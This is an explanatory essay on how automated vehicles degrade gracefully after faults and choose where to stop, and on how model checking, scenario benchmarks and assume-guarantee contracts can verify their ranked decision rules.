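An autonomous system doesn't always need to hand over control or stop when something breaks. Sometimes it can lose some of its abilities and continue safely with the rest, which engineers call graceful degradation. Brettin and colleagues describe earlier work by Colwell and colleagues (2018), who shrink the ODD to fit what still works and call the result a "restricted operational domain".

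Suppose a damaged sensor halves the distance at which a car can reliably detect an obstacle, from 139 to about 70 metres. To be able to stop within that distance when braking at 4 m/s², the car must lower its top speed from 120 to about 85 km/h, ignoring any delay before it brakes. Speed falls proportionally less than the range because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The car can finish its trip, but it may hold up other traffic on a fast motorway.

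What a car can do after a fault depends on decisions its manufacturer made years earlier. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) treats the car's task after a fault as part of the hardware design. For each fault, the designers choose whether the car must carry on as normal, keep driving with reduced abilities, or only perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. Each choice determines which functions must survive the fault and at what level.

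Their method calculates what survives. If two sensors contribute scores of q₁ and q₂ to a function, their combined score is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂).

Two sensors with scores of 0.7 and 0.6 have a combined score of 0.88. If the better one fails, the score drops to 0.6, about 68% of the original. If driving on requires 80% and stopping safely requires 50%, the car is allowed to stop but not to drive on. The method also compares sensing with the other layers, such as computing, power and braking, and uses the weakest. A car whose backup computer retained only 40% would therefore fail both requirements, even with excellent cameras.

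A second test checks each direction separately, because a car can have plenty of sensor coverage overall and still be blind to the rear on one side. Such a car could stop in its lane but couldn't safely move to the hard shoulder.

Only designs that pass both tests are compared on cost, so savings can't make up for a lack of safety. In a hypothetical level 4 car, removing parts alone offered little. Relocating parts and merging functions worked better, and the best design cost 5.55% less than the original. It remained cheaper under all 5,000 combinations of economic assumptions that Ferreira and Fallahi sampled. The inputs were invented, so the results show that the method runs but not what a real manufacturer would save.

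The method's discussion of costs includes wiring, validation, maintenance and software support, but not the time lost by everybody stuck behind a car that can only stop. A manufacturer that followed the method as it stands would therefore have a reason to choose "stop only" whenever this was cheaper and met the safety thresholds, even if it delayed other people more.

### Stopping in other people's way

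Stopping can be a value judgement, although engineers tend to treat it as the neutral option when a car can't decide what to do. It is neutral in an empty car park, but not across the exit of a fire station, where the car could block a fire engine.

Regulation 157 already contains some judgements of this kind, including how much extra risk the driver behind should bear to get a stranded car off the road. The car has to stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, changing lanes if necessary. In an ordinary lane change it shouldn't make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.0 m/s², but in a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach the hard shoulder the limit rises to 3.7 m/s². The minimum gap behind the car also falls from the distance it covers in one second to the distance it covers in half a second.

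The regulation is less clear about people who aren't on the road. During the manoeuvre, the car has to minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. A patient waiting at home for an ambulance is neither, so the rule, read literally, doesn't require the car to consider that patient when it chooses where to stop.

Ambulances also show how a correct handover can end badly. The regulation lists approaching emergency vehicles among the unplanned events that may require a transition demand. Suppose a car travelling at 60 km/h detects an ambulance 150 metres behind it, travelling at 100 km/h. The car issues a transition demand. If the driver hasn't responded after 10 seconds, the car begins to brake with the ambulance 39 metres behind it.

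The same regulation allows a car with good enough sensors to cross the lane markings by itself to form a corridor for emergency vehicles, where traffic rules or common practice call for it. Such a car doesn't need to ask the driver to take over. A more capable car with its priorities fixed beforehand is therefore probably the better answer to this conflict, since no driver could be expected to resolve it in the time available.

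Regulators are still working out what counts as a good stop under the new UN rules. In April 2026, SAE proposed a clarification that would require every automated vehicle leaving its ODD to aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it has a human to fall back on. SAE (2026) also pointed out, in *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC*, that the rules don't define an unsafe place to stop. Under the reporting item on failed fallbacks, a manufacturer must report a vehicle that doesn't reach a mitigated risk condition when it should, but not one that reaches this condition in an unsafe place, so a robotaxi that stops across the exit of a fire station could count as a success.

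A ranking with thresholds would allow a better choice than a strict ranking. Suppose a robotaxi loses part of its sensing on a narrow street, with a fire engine behind it and a lay-by 200 metres ahead. It can stop at once and block the street until somebody moves it, or crawl to the lay-by at 10 km/h, which takes 72 seconds and carries a slightly higher risk of a collision. If avoiding collisions has strict priority, however small the risk, the car stops at once. If its designers treat a very small risk of a slow collision as acceptable, the next rule in the ranking applies, and the car drives to the lay-by to let the fire engine pass.

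Somebody may still have to move the car after it has stopped. Under a draft of the guidance on the 2026 rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, vehicles should respond to instructions from police and other road safety agents, including instructions to give way or move aside. The manufacturer may arrange this through a remote operator or by letting the agent at the scene drive the car. Under Regulation 157, a car that has completed its manoeuvre may not move off again without manual input, so if the driver is unconscious, a firefighter may have to get in and move it.

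## Testing and model checking a single agent's choices

When a firefighter has to move a robotaxi out of a fire engine's way, the software may have failed to follow a ranking that put emergency vehicles above a quick stop, or the designers may have given it the wrong ranking, which it followed perfectly. A computer can search exhaustively for the first kind of mistake, but it can check whether the ranking itself is right only against a standard that people supply.

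Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, divide the properties that engineers can check into two kinds. The first kind concerns the agent's decision mechanism, for example that it always chooses the least bad option by its own standards. The second concerns the standards themselves, which engineers check by taking a scenario where they already know the right action and confirming that the agent takes it.

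### Checking every choice an agent could make

Model checking searches every state a system can reach for one that violates a stated property. It suits systems that separate high-level choices, made by a program called a rational agent, from steering and braking. The agent has beliefs (its information about the world, which may be false), goals, and plans that set out what to do when a particular belief or goal arises.

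In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis gives a small example of an agent with two rules: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow a path if there is one. The agent's two yes-or-no beliefs have four combinations, and the checker tries the agent on all of them. Having both an obstacle and a path is awkward because both rules apply. A human tester might forget to try that combination, but an exhaustive search includes it.

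In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) aim to show that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They replace □¬bad with □B¬bad, where □ means "at every future moment", ¬ means "not" and B means "the agent believes". This is narrower than proving that an aircraft never hits anything, which would require a model of the weather, the engines and other air traffic.

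Their checker can run the agent's real program, rather than a simplified model of it, along every possible path. This is much slower, but it removes the risk that the model and the program differ.

### Ranked principles for an unmanned aircraft

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues founded the work on model checking ethical choices with *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016). They built an agent that selects plans by an ethical policy, and showed that a model checker can prove the agent picks the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs.

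The policy puts principles, such as "do not harm people", in a total order by how bad it is to violate each one, with ties allowed. Dennis explains that the agent compares two plans by setting aside the principles both violate and finding the worst remaining violation in each. The plan whose worst remaining violation is less serious is better. If these are equally serious, the plan with fewer violations is better. Unlike a rulebook, the policy doesn't score how badly a plan violates a principle.

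An earlier paper on the prototype, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues' *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, works through three cases that the team developed with a retired air force navigator and a private pilot. In one, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Higher numbers are worse:

| Route | What the aircraft might hit or damage |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Itself (1), runway lights (2) |
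| Turn right | Itself (1), a member of staff (3) |
| Continue straight on | An aircraft with people on board (4) |

Here the ordering is left ≻ right ≻ straight on, so the aircraft turns left. In another case it is low on fuel and can land in a field with people, in a field with power lines, or on an empty road. It rejects the field with people because harming people is the worst violation. Landing at either of the other two sites endangers important infrastructure, but the power lines add a risk of hitting something on the ground, so it lands on the road.

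In the third case, another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules of the air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The agent then has three plans left:

- Turn left, which violates the right-turn rule (φ₁).
- Make an emergency landing, which violates the minimum height of 500 feet (φ₂) and risks hitting objects on the ground (φ₃) and other aircraft (φ₄).
- Return to base, which risks hitting other aircraft (φ₄).

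It turns left, and when that fails too, it returns to base. The team checked this case with the intruder free to appear or disappear at any moment, so that each plan might succeed or fail. One of the four properties they proved is

□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄])).

This formula means that, at every moment, if the agent believes its chosen plan risks hitting another aircraft, it also believes that every plan it hasn't yet tried risks this. The other three formulas do the same for φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, but allow the untried plans to violate more serious principles instead. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

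These four formulas don't quite establish that the agent always picks the best plan. Suppose the left turn has failed and a faulty agent chooses the emergency landing over returning to base. Returning to base is better because it violates only φ₄. But since it does violate φ₄, all four formulas still hold and the faulty agent passes. Dennis and colleagues point out that further formulas of the same kind can establish the stronger claim.

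For the aircraft work, Dennis lists three ways of varying the situation:

| What stayed fixed | What the checker varied | What it confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the plans | Every combination of violated principles | The agent picks the least unethical plan |
| The plans and their consequences | Which plans were available | The aircraft lands on a road only if no field is available |
| The plans and their consequences | Whether each plan succeeds | The agent picks the least unethical plan |

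The check on roads and fields tests the ranking, because it compares the agent's choice with an answer that people supplied. The check also depends on what the fields are like, because in the fuel example above, always preferring fields would send the aircraft towards people or power lines.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes another restriction on the guarantee. The agent assumes that its ordinary plans are ethical and consults the policy only in exceptional circumstances. As long as an ordinary plan works, the agent never compares it with a more ethical one.

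### An agent that follows the wrong ranking

The prototype paper accidentally shows how a ranking can go wrong. Its printed code for the brake failure reverses the numbers, assigning 4 to damaging the aircraft itself and 1 to hitting an aircraft with people on board. This is probably a slip in the listing, since the agent reportedly turned left. But an agent that used those numbers and still treated 4 as the worst would drive straight at the other aircraft, and a proof that it follows its policy would succeed.

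People can miss subtler errors even when they read the policy carefully. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that can turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. Its designers assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because that uses electricity, and +10 to people's safety. The home follows the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. When a fire breaks out at night, people need light to leave. Since the lights have a negative value and are the means of escape, the home doesn't tell anyone to evacuate.

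The developers hadn't noticed this and at first couldn't agree how to fix it. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of the lights, so that the means of escape is no longer bad in itself. Their example is a good argument against relying on stakeholders to approve a list of values, because each number looks reasonable on its own.

A checker can catch this mistake if somebody states the right answer first. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), used the formula

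□(B(fire) → ◊D(evacuate)),

where ◊ means "eventually" and D means that the agent attempts an action. In words: whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it will eventually try to evacuate the house. The checker tried every combination and sequence of contexts, such as night-time or a parent wrapping presents, because the agent's values change with the context. If the formula fails, the checker returns a counterexample, which helps users find the value that caused it.

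The formula held for two agents with different ethical theories. The utilitarian agent adds up benefits, while the Kantian agent first rules out any option that uses somebody merely as a means and then adds up benefits among the rest. The proof shows what both agents do in a fire, which is evacuate, but it does not show which agent a family should want. Only the utilitarian agent, for example, will switch on a games console to keep the children quiet while a parent watches television.

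More recent work has extended the method. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a system by Ghosh and Smith that classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, then checks them in changing contexts, with a drone as the test case. The paper proposes applying such checks throughout an AI system's development. *Formal verification of moral values in MAS* replaces model checking with logical proof for agents that order conflicting moral rules. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends the original agent language and checker, partly because the checking happens before deployment and doesn't slow the agent down.

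### Too many states and false beliefs

Fifty-four states is very few, but the number grows quickly with each new belief or option, a problem known as state explosion. Dennis and Fisher describe a robot that compares tasks under Asimov's three laws of robotics, a code from science fiction used only for testing. Under each law, either task in a pair could be better, or the two could be equal. The model checker tried all the combinations for two or three tasks.

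Three tasks form three pairs, so there are 3³ = 27 combinations for each law and 27³ = 19,683 for all three laws. Four tasks form six pairs, which raises the total to about 387 million. Leaving out circular comparisons reduces these totals to 2,197 and 421,875, but adding the fourth task still multiplies the number of combinations by about 192.

Engineers usually respond by making the problem smaller. They can reduce a stream of sensor data to a handful of beliefs. They can also check one agent at a time and combine the results by logic, as Dennis and colleagues recommend, although the combined guarantee then depends on what the other agents do. In *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mendez and Brännström (2026) check a given sequence of states and actions. This check always finishes, but it covers only that sequence. Their framework also excludes sets of conflicting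 rules, so it can't be used to judge a car that had to break one rule to keep another.

Reducing the world to beliefs creates a different problem. If the aircraft with failed brakes doesn't detect a second member of staff standing on the left, it turns left and may hit them. The proof still holds, because the agent chose the best plan according to its beliefs.

Dennis and colleagues accept this. They argue that a proof about the whole world would depend on many assumptions hidden in the model, whereas a proof about the agent's beliefs makes them explicit. A proof about beliefs also addresses whether the agent decides well on the information it has, a question regulators ask about human pilots. This seems a fair defence of the method, but a manufacturer still needs separate evidence that the beliefs are usually true.

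Some of that evidence can be formal. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes a method by Manginas and colleagues that checks a neural network together with the logic that uses its output. It tests whether small changes to the input could change the conclusion. Exact answers are too hard to compute for large systems, so the method calculates cautious bounds and may fail to confirm a system that is sound. Even a perfect result would cover only small changes to an image, so it would not show how the system handles a person hidden behind a lorry.

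Engineers can also quantify the remaining risk. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) studied a "governor" that filters a robot's options. In one case, the robot tries to stop a person from falling into a hole. Dennis reports that the team proved the person is safe if the robot can always find a safe path to them, then used a probabilistic checker to calculate how likely a fall was.

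### From driving conditions to test scenarios

A road test or a detailed simulation can include the cameras, brakes and other drivers that a proof about an agent's beliefs leaves out, but it covers only the situations someone chose to test. An ODD lists conditions rather than events, so testers still have to specify what happens under those conditions.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, combine the two. They list 21 behaviours, of which eight are for motorways, eight for cities and five for depots. They divide the conditions into six layers: road geometry, signs and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environment, and digital information. A family of scenarios is then

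S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω,

where b is a behaviour, ω fixes a value for every layer, and ⊗ means performing the behaviour under those conditions.

In their example, b is a lane change. The conditions are night, rain, a slippery three-lane motorway, and another vehicle cutting into the target lane 1.5 seconds from a collision. To pass the test, the car must keep a minimum time to collision, which they raise by an illustrative 20% for the rain and darkness. It must also limit its sideways acceleration and settle in the middle of the new lane within 3 seconds.

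Such a test checks whether the car meets all its requirements, not what it gives up when it can't. Shinde and colleagues assess every behaviour for safety, compliance, comfort and efficiency, and state that these four aren't in order of priority. Their list of behaviours, which they call illustrative, includes responding to emergency vehicles on motorways but not in cities, so a robotaxi company that relied on it would have no test for how its cars respond to an ambulance in a city.

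### Searching for conflicts

To test a ranking, engineers need situations in which the car can't satisfy every goal. Rakow and colleagues' conflict model gives them a way to search for these. Take the robotaxi's goals again: E (let emergency vehicles through), L (obey the lane markings) and T (arrive on time). The car can stay in its lane or move onto the shoulder, which takes some time. Four yes-or-no conditions describe the scene:

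- Is an ambulance behind?
- Is the shoulder free?
- Is the line solid?
- Is the car short of time?

This makes 16 combinations. Without an ambulance, the car satisfies every goal by staying in its lane. If the shoulder is occupied, it can't let the ambulance through whatever its ranking. That leaves four combinations, and in one of them, with a broken line and time to spare, moving over satisfies everything. The remaining three are conflicts:

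| Line | Time | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | To spare | E against L |
| Broken | Short | E against T |
| Solid | Short | E against both L and T |

A car with the order L ≻ E would behave the same as one with E ≻ L in the other 13 combinations, so a tester could run all 13 without learning which order the car has. In a real search, the tester also has to establish that the traffic can reach each conflict from an ordinary starting point. Testing a solid line beside a free shoulder is of little use if no road in the car's ODD has both.

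Engineers can write the conflicts as Traffic Sequence Charts, the graphical language that Rakow and colleagues plan to use for their domains. A chart is a sequence of pictures, like a comic strip. Each picture shows how road users are positioned relative to one another for a period of time, and every symbol has an exact mathematical meaning. A chart can also have two parts, and traffic that matches the first must then match the second.

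For the conflict between E and L, the first part could show the ambulance at most 50 metres behind the car, with a solid line and a free shoulder alongside. The second could show the car on the shoulder within 5 seconds. A team that chooses L ≻ E would keep the first part and change the second to show the car still in its lane. The first part defines the test, and the second records the value judgement, which a regulator can read without knowing any code.

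### The ScenicRules benchmark

*ScenicRules* (Chang et al., February 2026) tests driving software against ranked rules. It begins with two real drives, one in which a Waymo car swerved almost into the oncoming lane to avoid a fallen scooter rider, and one in which a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. The paper's baseline ranking of the rules supports the Waymo's choice but counts against the Tesla's if the puddle threatened only the passengers' comfort.

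The 19 rules form seven groups, listed here from highest to lowest priority, with the last two together at the bottom:

- Safety-critical rules, such as avoiding collisions.
- Road compliance.
- Safety-enhancing rules, which promote safer and smoother traffic.
- Social interpretability, which makes the car predictable to others.
- Precautionary measures against possible future risks.
- Progress towards the destination.
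- Passenger comfort.

Nineteen rules have more than 10³⁵ possible partial orders, so users rearrange whole groups of rules instead. At a busy junction, for example, users move predictability up because a hesitant car confuses other road users. An algorithm can also choose the order of the groups from human judgements. It tries swapping each pair of groups, keeps the swap that best matches the judgements, and repeats until no swap improves the match. On the team's data, it stopped within two rounds and did as well as trying every order of the groups.

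If the order of principles changes with context, cases where contexts overlap need to be checked too. Chang and colleagues suggest one change for ambulances on a call and another for cars with weak brakes, but they don't specify an order for an ambulance on a call with weak brakes. Dennis and colleagues had the same difficulty with their aircraft. Each context may rank principles that the other doesn't mention, and the agent then can't compare one context's principles with the other's.

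The benchmark has 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents. For the near-accidents, the team gave summaries of collision reports from California to a language model, which turned them into simulation programs that usually needed only small corrections. Each scenario allows a range of values for settings such as speed and braking force. A search program picks 30 sets of values per scenario, using earlier results to look for values that lead to worse results. That makes 6,810 simulated drives for each system, or about 38 hours at 20 seconds each.

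Chang and colleagues tested two simple systems, a rule-based planner that follows a given path and a system that learned to drive by trial and error. Each broken rule adds 2ᵐ to a drive's error, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. Breaking one rule therefore adds more to the error than breaking all the rules below it. The researchers scaled the total so that breaking every rule gives an error of 1.

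| Scenarios | Drives with a broken rule, planner | Drives with a broken rule, learned | Average error, planner | Average error, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 | 0.105 |

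The planner did better in ordinary traffic and much worse in near-accidents, perhaps because a system that follows a given path can't do much to avoid a sudden hazard. A drive counts as a failure if it breaks any rule, including one on comfort, so the high percentages are less alarming than they look. The error also doesn't depend on severity, so a bump at walking pace counts as much as a crash at full speed.

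More importantly, the results don't show whether a system chose badly. In one scenario, the car goes straight through a junction while an oncoming vehicle turns across its path. The car hits the vehicle in one simulated drive, and in another it swerves and avoids the collision but ends up off the road and on the wrong side. Both count as failures, although swerving is the right choice under the ranking if braking wouldn't have prevented the collision. The formula for the aircraft compares the chosen plan with the alternatives, and ScenicRules would need a similar comparison to test whether a car follows its ranking.

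### How much of the domain the tests cover

Tests can't cover every scenario. If each of Shinde and colleagues' six layers had only five possible settings, the 21 behaviours would produce 328,125 families of scenarios, each with its own range of speeds and distances. If a fault occurs in 1% of a scenario's range, 30 random drives would miss it about 74% of the time. A search that concentrates on bad results should do better, but nobody can say by how much without knowing where the faults are.

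Chang and colleagues respond by choosing scenarios that differ as much as possible. They describe each scenario with a short list of attributes, such as the car's manoeuvre and the position and manoeuvre of every other road user, then repeatedly add the scenario least like those already chosen. With two other vehicles and a pedestrian, 100 scenarios represent 3,232 possibilities, and every scenario left out differs from a chosen one in at most two of seven attributes.

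Changing just two attributes can still matter a great deal, since a change to one vehicle's position and manoeuvre can replace a car following behind with one turning across the road ahead. The generator for the common scenarios also includes only cars and pedestrians, so none of those 200 scenarios contains an ambulance.

Shinde and colleagues know of no published measure of how well a set of tests covers the required behaviours. They propose developing one and using it to find which behaviours a fleet's recorded drives already cover. For a value ordering, a more useful measure might be the share of ranked pairs that come into conflict in at least one test. Seven groups of rules form only 21 pairs, so a team could realistically test every pair that can conflict. The team would still have to vary the road, the weather and the severity of each violation.

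## Contracts between agents

When engineers test one car, they also decide how everyone around it behaves, which they can't do on the road. Suppose a robotaxi keeps a sensible gap to the car ahead, and a van cuts into the gap and brakes hard. The robotaxi may hit the van even if it ranks safety first and follows that ranking perfectly. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore consider guaranteeing anything about one agent an ill-posed problem unless something is assumed about the others. An ODD doesn't supply that assumption, because it leaves out how other road users behave.

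Engineers usually state such assumptions in an assume-guarantee contract, a promise to behave in a stated way as long as the surroundings behave as assumed. They have long used these contracts between the parts of a program, and here the contracts are between vehicles.

### What a car expects and what it promises

Phan-Minh and colleagues define an assume-guarantee profile as a pair (A, G):

- A contains the preferences that the agent expects its surroundings to have.
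- G contains the preferences that the agent itself must follow as long as its surroundings act in accordance with A.

The preferences are rankings of properties such as safety and lawfulness. The car chooses by counting the satisfied properties in each rank. G is a single ranking because a manufacturer can specify exactly how its own car decides, while A is a set of rankings because other drivers vary. In the paper, A contains every ranking that includes safety and lawfulness and puts nothing above safety. It therefore includes the ranking of an ambulance that puts speed above traffic law and that of a family car with the opposite order, but not that of a driver who would risk a crash to be on time.

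The paper also puts a basic profile into words, as axioms that a government could impose while manufacturers fill in the rest of the ranking:

| What the car assumes about others | What the car promises |
|---|---|
| They won't make a collision inevitable | It won't make a collision inevitable |
| They often obey traffic law, but not always | It obeys traffic law unless that leads to an inevitable collision |
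| | It breaks the law to escape a deadlock only if it can do so safely |

An action is blameworthy if the agent breaks its own guarantee, this makes another agent's assumption false, and something bad happens as a result.

### Debris in the road

In one of the paper's examples, two cars approach each other. Car Y finds debris on its side of the road and can either wait or illegally pass it on the other side. Car X, coming the other way, can keep its speed or accelerate. Both cars rank avoiding a collision first. After that, X ranks lawfulness above performance, and Y does the reverse.

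| | Y waits | Y passes |
|---|---|---|
| X keeps its speed | No crash, Y is stuck | No crash, Y gets past |
| X accelerates | No crash, X gains time, Y is stuck | Crash |

If Y waits, X's best option is to accelerate. If X keeps its speed, Y's best option is to pass. Each car has the other's ranking but still cannot predict from it what the other will do.

Under Phan-Minh and colleagues' definition, blame for a crash would depend on timing, although they don't assign it themselves. If Y has already pulled out when X accelerates, X makes the collision inevitable and is to blame. Y is on the wrong side of the road, but its promise allows that as a safe way out of a deadlock. If X is already accelerating when Y pulls out, passing isn't safe, and Y is to blame.

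If two cautious cars move at the same moment and crash, each having expected the other to hold back, neither action alone made the crash inevitable. Each car followed its ranking, given its prediction of what the other would do. Arguably neither broke its contract, so the definition assigns blame to neither.

False beliefs can have the same effect. In another example, two cars approach a yellow light. X wrongly believes that the light is about to turn red and slows down, while Y correctly expects it to stay yellow and keeps going. They collide, presumably because Y is behind X. Both cars acted on the right ranking, and the paper attributes the crash to perception. To assign blame, the contract would also have to cover how carefully a car checks its beliefs.

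The simplest way to avoid the crash at the debris is for X to keep its speed and Y to wait, since each choice is safe whatever the other car does, but then Y stays where it is.

### Do the promises fit together?

Phan-Minh and colleagues call a group of agents compatible if each agent's guarantee is among the rankings that every other agent assumes. Checking this for 20 cars takes 380 comparisons, or 20 if all the cars make the same assumptions. A single car that ranks punctuality above safety makes the group incompatible, and then no car's correct behaviour is guaranteed.

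The two cars at the debris can crash even though they are compatible. Cai (2021) builds on the profiles in a doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interpretable Autonomous Systems Design*, and concludes from such cases that agents can't coordinate through rankings alone and also need rules about who goes first.

These promises also look circular, because each car keeps its promise only while the others keep theirs. Reasoning one step at a time avoids the circularity. If every car has complied so far, every car can comply in the next step.

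### Space that only one vehicle may use

*Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022) bases a whole traffic system on this kind of reasoning. A central program, the Runtime, allocates each vehicle a stretch of free road along its route. The vehicles move for one short cycle, report their new positions and speeds, and receive new stretches.

Let f be the length of a vehicle's free space, v its speed and B(v) its stopping distance at that speed. During the cycle, the vehicle travels a distance d and ends at speed v′. The Runtime then gives it a new space of length f′.

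| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | It can stop within its space: B(v) ≤ f | After moving, it can still stop within that space: d + B(v′) ≤ f |
| Runtime | Every vehicle stayed in its space, and the unused parts don't overlap | The new spaces don't overlap, and each is at least as long as the unused part of the old one: f′ ≥ f − d |

Together the contracts preserve an invariant, a property that remains true after every step. Here the invariant is that every vehicle can stop within its space and no two spaces overlap. The proof goes as follows:

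1. The invariant is true at the start.
2. The vehicles move. Each could stop within its space, so its contract applies and it still can. The unused parts don't overlap, because they are pieces of spaces that didn't.
3. The Runtime's assumption is now true, so it allocates new spaces that don't overlap. Each is at least f − d long, which is at least B(v′), so every vehicle can stop within its new space.
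4. The invariant is therefore true at the start of the next cycle, and the same argument applies again.

Since the vehicles never leave their spaces, they never collide, however many there are.

This is useful only if a real car can keep its contract. Bozga and Sifakis show that it can by letting the car choose the highest of three accelerations that fits its space. With their sample figures (a cycle of 1 second, acceleration of 2.5 m/s² and braking of 3.4 m/s²), a car travelling at 10 m/s has these options:

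| Option | Distance travelled | Stopping distance afterwards | Space needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 11.3 m | 23.0 m | 34.2 m |
| Keep the same speed | 10.0 m | 14.7 m | 24.7 m |
| Brake | 8.3 m | 6.4 m | 14.7 m |

The car keeps its speed when it has 30 metres of free space and brakes when it has 20 metres. It can always stop within the free space, because stopping takes 14.7 metres and the contract assumes that at least that much is free.

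### Traffic rules as limits on space

Avoiding collisions isn't enough for a junction, where somebody has to go first. Bozga and Sifakis write traffic rules in temporal logic, in the form

□(φ → N ψ),

where □ again means "at every future moment" and N means "in the next cycle". The condition φ describes a situation, and ψ limits the speed of one vehicle. For example, if two vehicles are waiting at stop signs at the same junction and the other one has waited longer, this one's speed must be zero in the next cycle.

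The Runtime doesn't control speeds, so the method translates each rule into a limit on free space. The safe-distance rule becomes a limit that stops a vehicle's free space from extending past the vehicle in front. When several rules apply, the Runtime uses the nearest limit. Bozga and Sifakis prove that this works for their rules on following, stop signs, merging and speed limits. Traffic lights need further assumptions about how the lights work and how crossing vehicles behave.

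Because the system uses the nearest limit, every traffic rule applies at once and none overrides another, so the system has no value ordering among these rules. The translation also preserves only upper limits on speed, unless vehicles always drive as fast as their space allows. It would lose a rule that a car must keep moving to clear the exit of a fire station, because a car may always use less space than it has.

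### Driving without a coordinator

Ordinary roads have no Runtime, so in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2024) let each vehicle work out its own free space from what it can see and who has right of way. They reduce driving to following a road, merging and crossing. If a vehicle drives safely in each of these situations, and the transitions between them meet some simple conditions, it drives safely throughout its journey.

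At a merge or crossing, the car first approaches cautiously, ready to stop, and then proceeds once a clearance condition is true. For a merge with a yield sign, the condition is

V × T + B(V) ≤ D,

where V is the speed limit on the main road, T is the time the car needs to reach the merging point, and D is the distance from that point to the approaching vehicle. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and the car needs 4 seconds. The other vehicle could travel 56 metres in that time and would need another 28 metres to stop, so the car waits for a gap of 84 metres.

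If the car can't detect any approaching vehicle, it has to act as if there were one at the edge of its view, travelling at the speed limit. This is sensible, but at a bend with only 60 metres of visibility the car would wait at the sign indefinitely, even if the main road were empty.

*Specifying Safety of Autonomous Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic* (Arechiga, 2019) presents contracts under which traffic is collision-free if every participant complies. Engineers can also use these contracts to evaluate driving software. Preliminary evidence suggests that the contracts are no more restrictive than existing safety guidelines for human drivers.

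### People who sign nothing

Human drivers haven't agreed to any of these contracts, so a merging car that keeps its contract may still be hit. Suppose the vehicle approaching the merge is travelling at 70 km/h instead of 50. After 4 seconds it is about 6 metres from the merging point and needs 56 metres to stop.

Other assumptions can fail without anybody misbehaving. The 2024 proof assumes that a vehicle's view never shrinks as it drives, but a fog bank would shrink it. It also assumes that a separate perception system describes the surroundings correctly. Such assumptions should be much easier to verify in a port or depot where one company runs every vehicle than in a city.

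One reply is to weaken the assumption so that it covers more drivers. Phan-Minh and colleagues already allow for drivers who sometimes break the law, as long as those drivers put safety first. The merging car could likewise allow for drivers who go 20 km/h over the limit. But the gap it needs would then grow from 84 to 133 metres, which leaves it fewer chances to merge, and in busy traffic such a gap may never come.

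Another reply is to monitor the assumptions. Bozga and Sifakis suggest using the Runtime to check whether vehicles drive safely and follow the traffic rules. The car with 20 metres of space should have braked from 10 m/s. If it keeps its speed, after one second it has 10 metres left and needs 14.7 to stop. The Runtime can detect the breach while the car is still inside its space, and not allocate the next 5 metres to any other vehicle. If another vehicle already has them, the Runtime can't take them back without breaking its own contract.

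### Safe and stationary

Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rules of the Road* that their safety guarantees would hold even if no car ever moved. They argue that a protocol must also guarantee that every car eventually reaches its destination.

Under the Runtime's traffic rules, vehicles in a roundabout can still block one another so that none can leave, while others wait to enter. Bozga and Sifakis add two requirements to prevent this. A vehicle with enough free space must move, and if all vehicles have stopped, the Runtime must find enough space for at least one. These ensure that some vehicle is always moving, but a particular vehicle could still wait forever.

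To keep the second promise, the Runtime has to limit how many vehicles enter any loop of roads. Suppose a loop has four junctions joined by four 50-metre roads, and each vehicle needs 10 metres. One vehicle can block each junction and five can fill each road, so 24 vehicles could block the loop. The Runtime has to hold vehicles back before that happens, so some wait outside while the loop still has room.

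The protocol by Cai and colleagues, which Cai's thesis develops further, makes a stronger promise to each car. It divides the road into a grid and time into steps:

1. Each car picks the action it would like to take, using a ranking of ten rules.
2. Cars further ahead in the same direction of travel decide first.
3. If a car wants to change lanes and this conflicts with the plans of a car beside or behind it, it sends that car a request.
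4. The car with the most tokens wins. A car gains a token whenever it fails to make progress and loses them all when it succeeds. An ID number breaks ties.
5. A car that receives a request and loses must brake.

The safety proof again uses an invariant. Every car starts with a safe backup plan, which is to brake as hard as possible until it stops, and no car may take an action that makes its own or another car's backup plan unsafe. Progress comes from the tokens, because a car that keeps losing eventually has more of them than its rivals.

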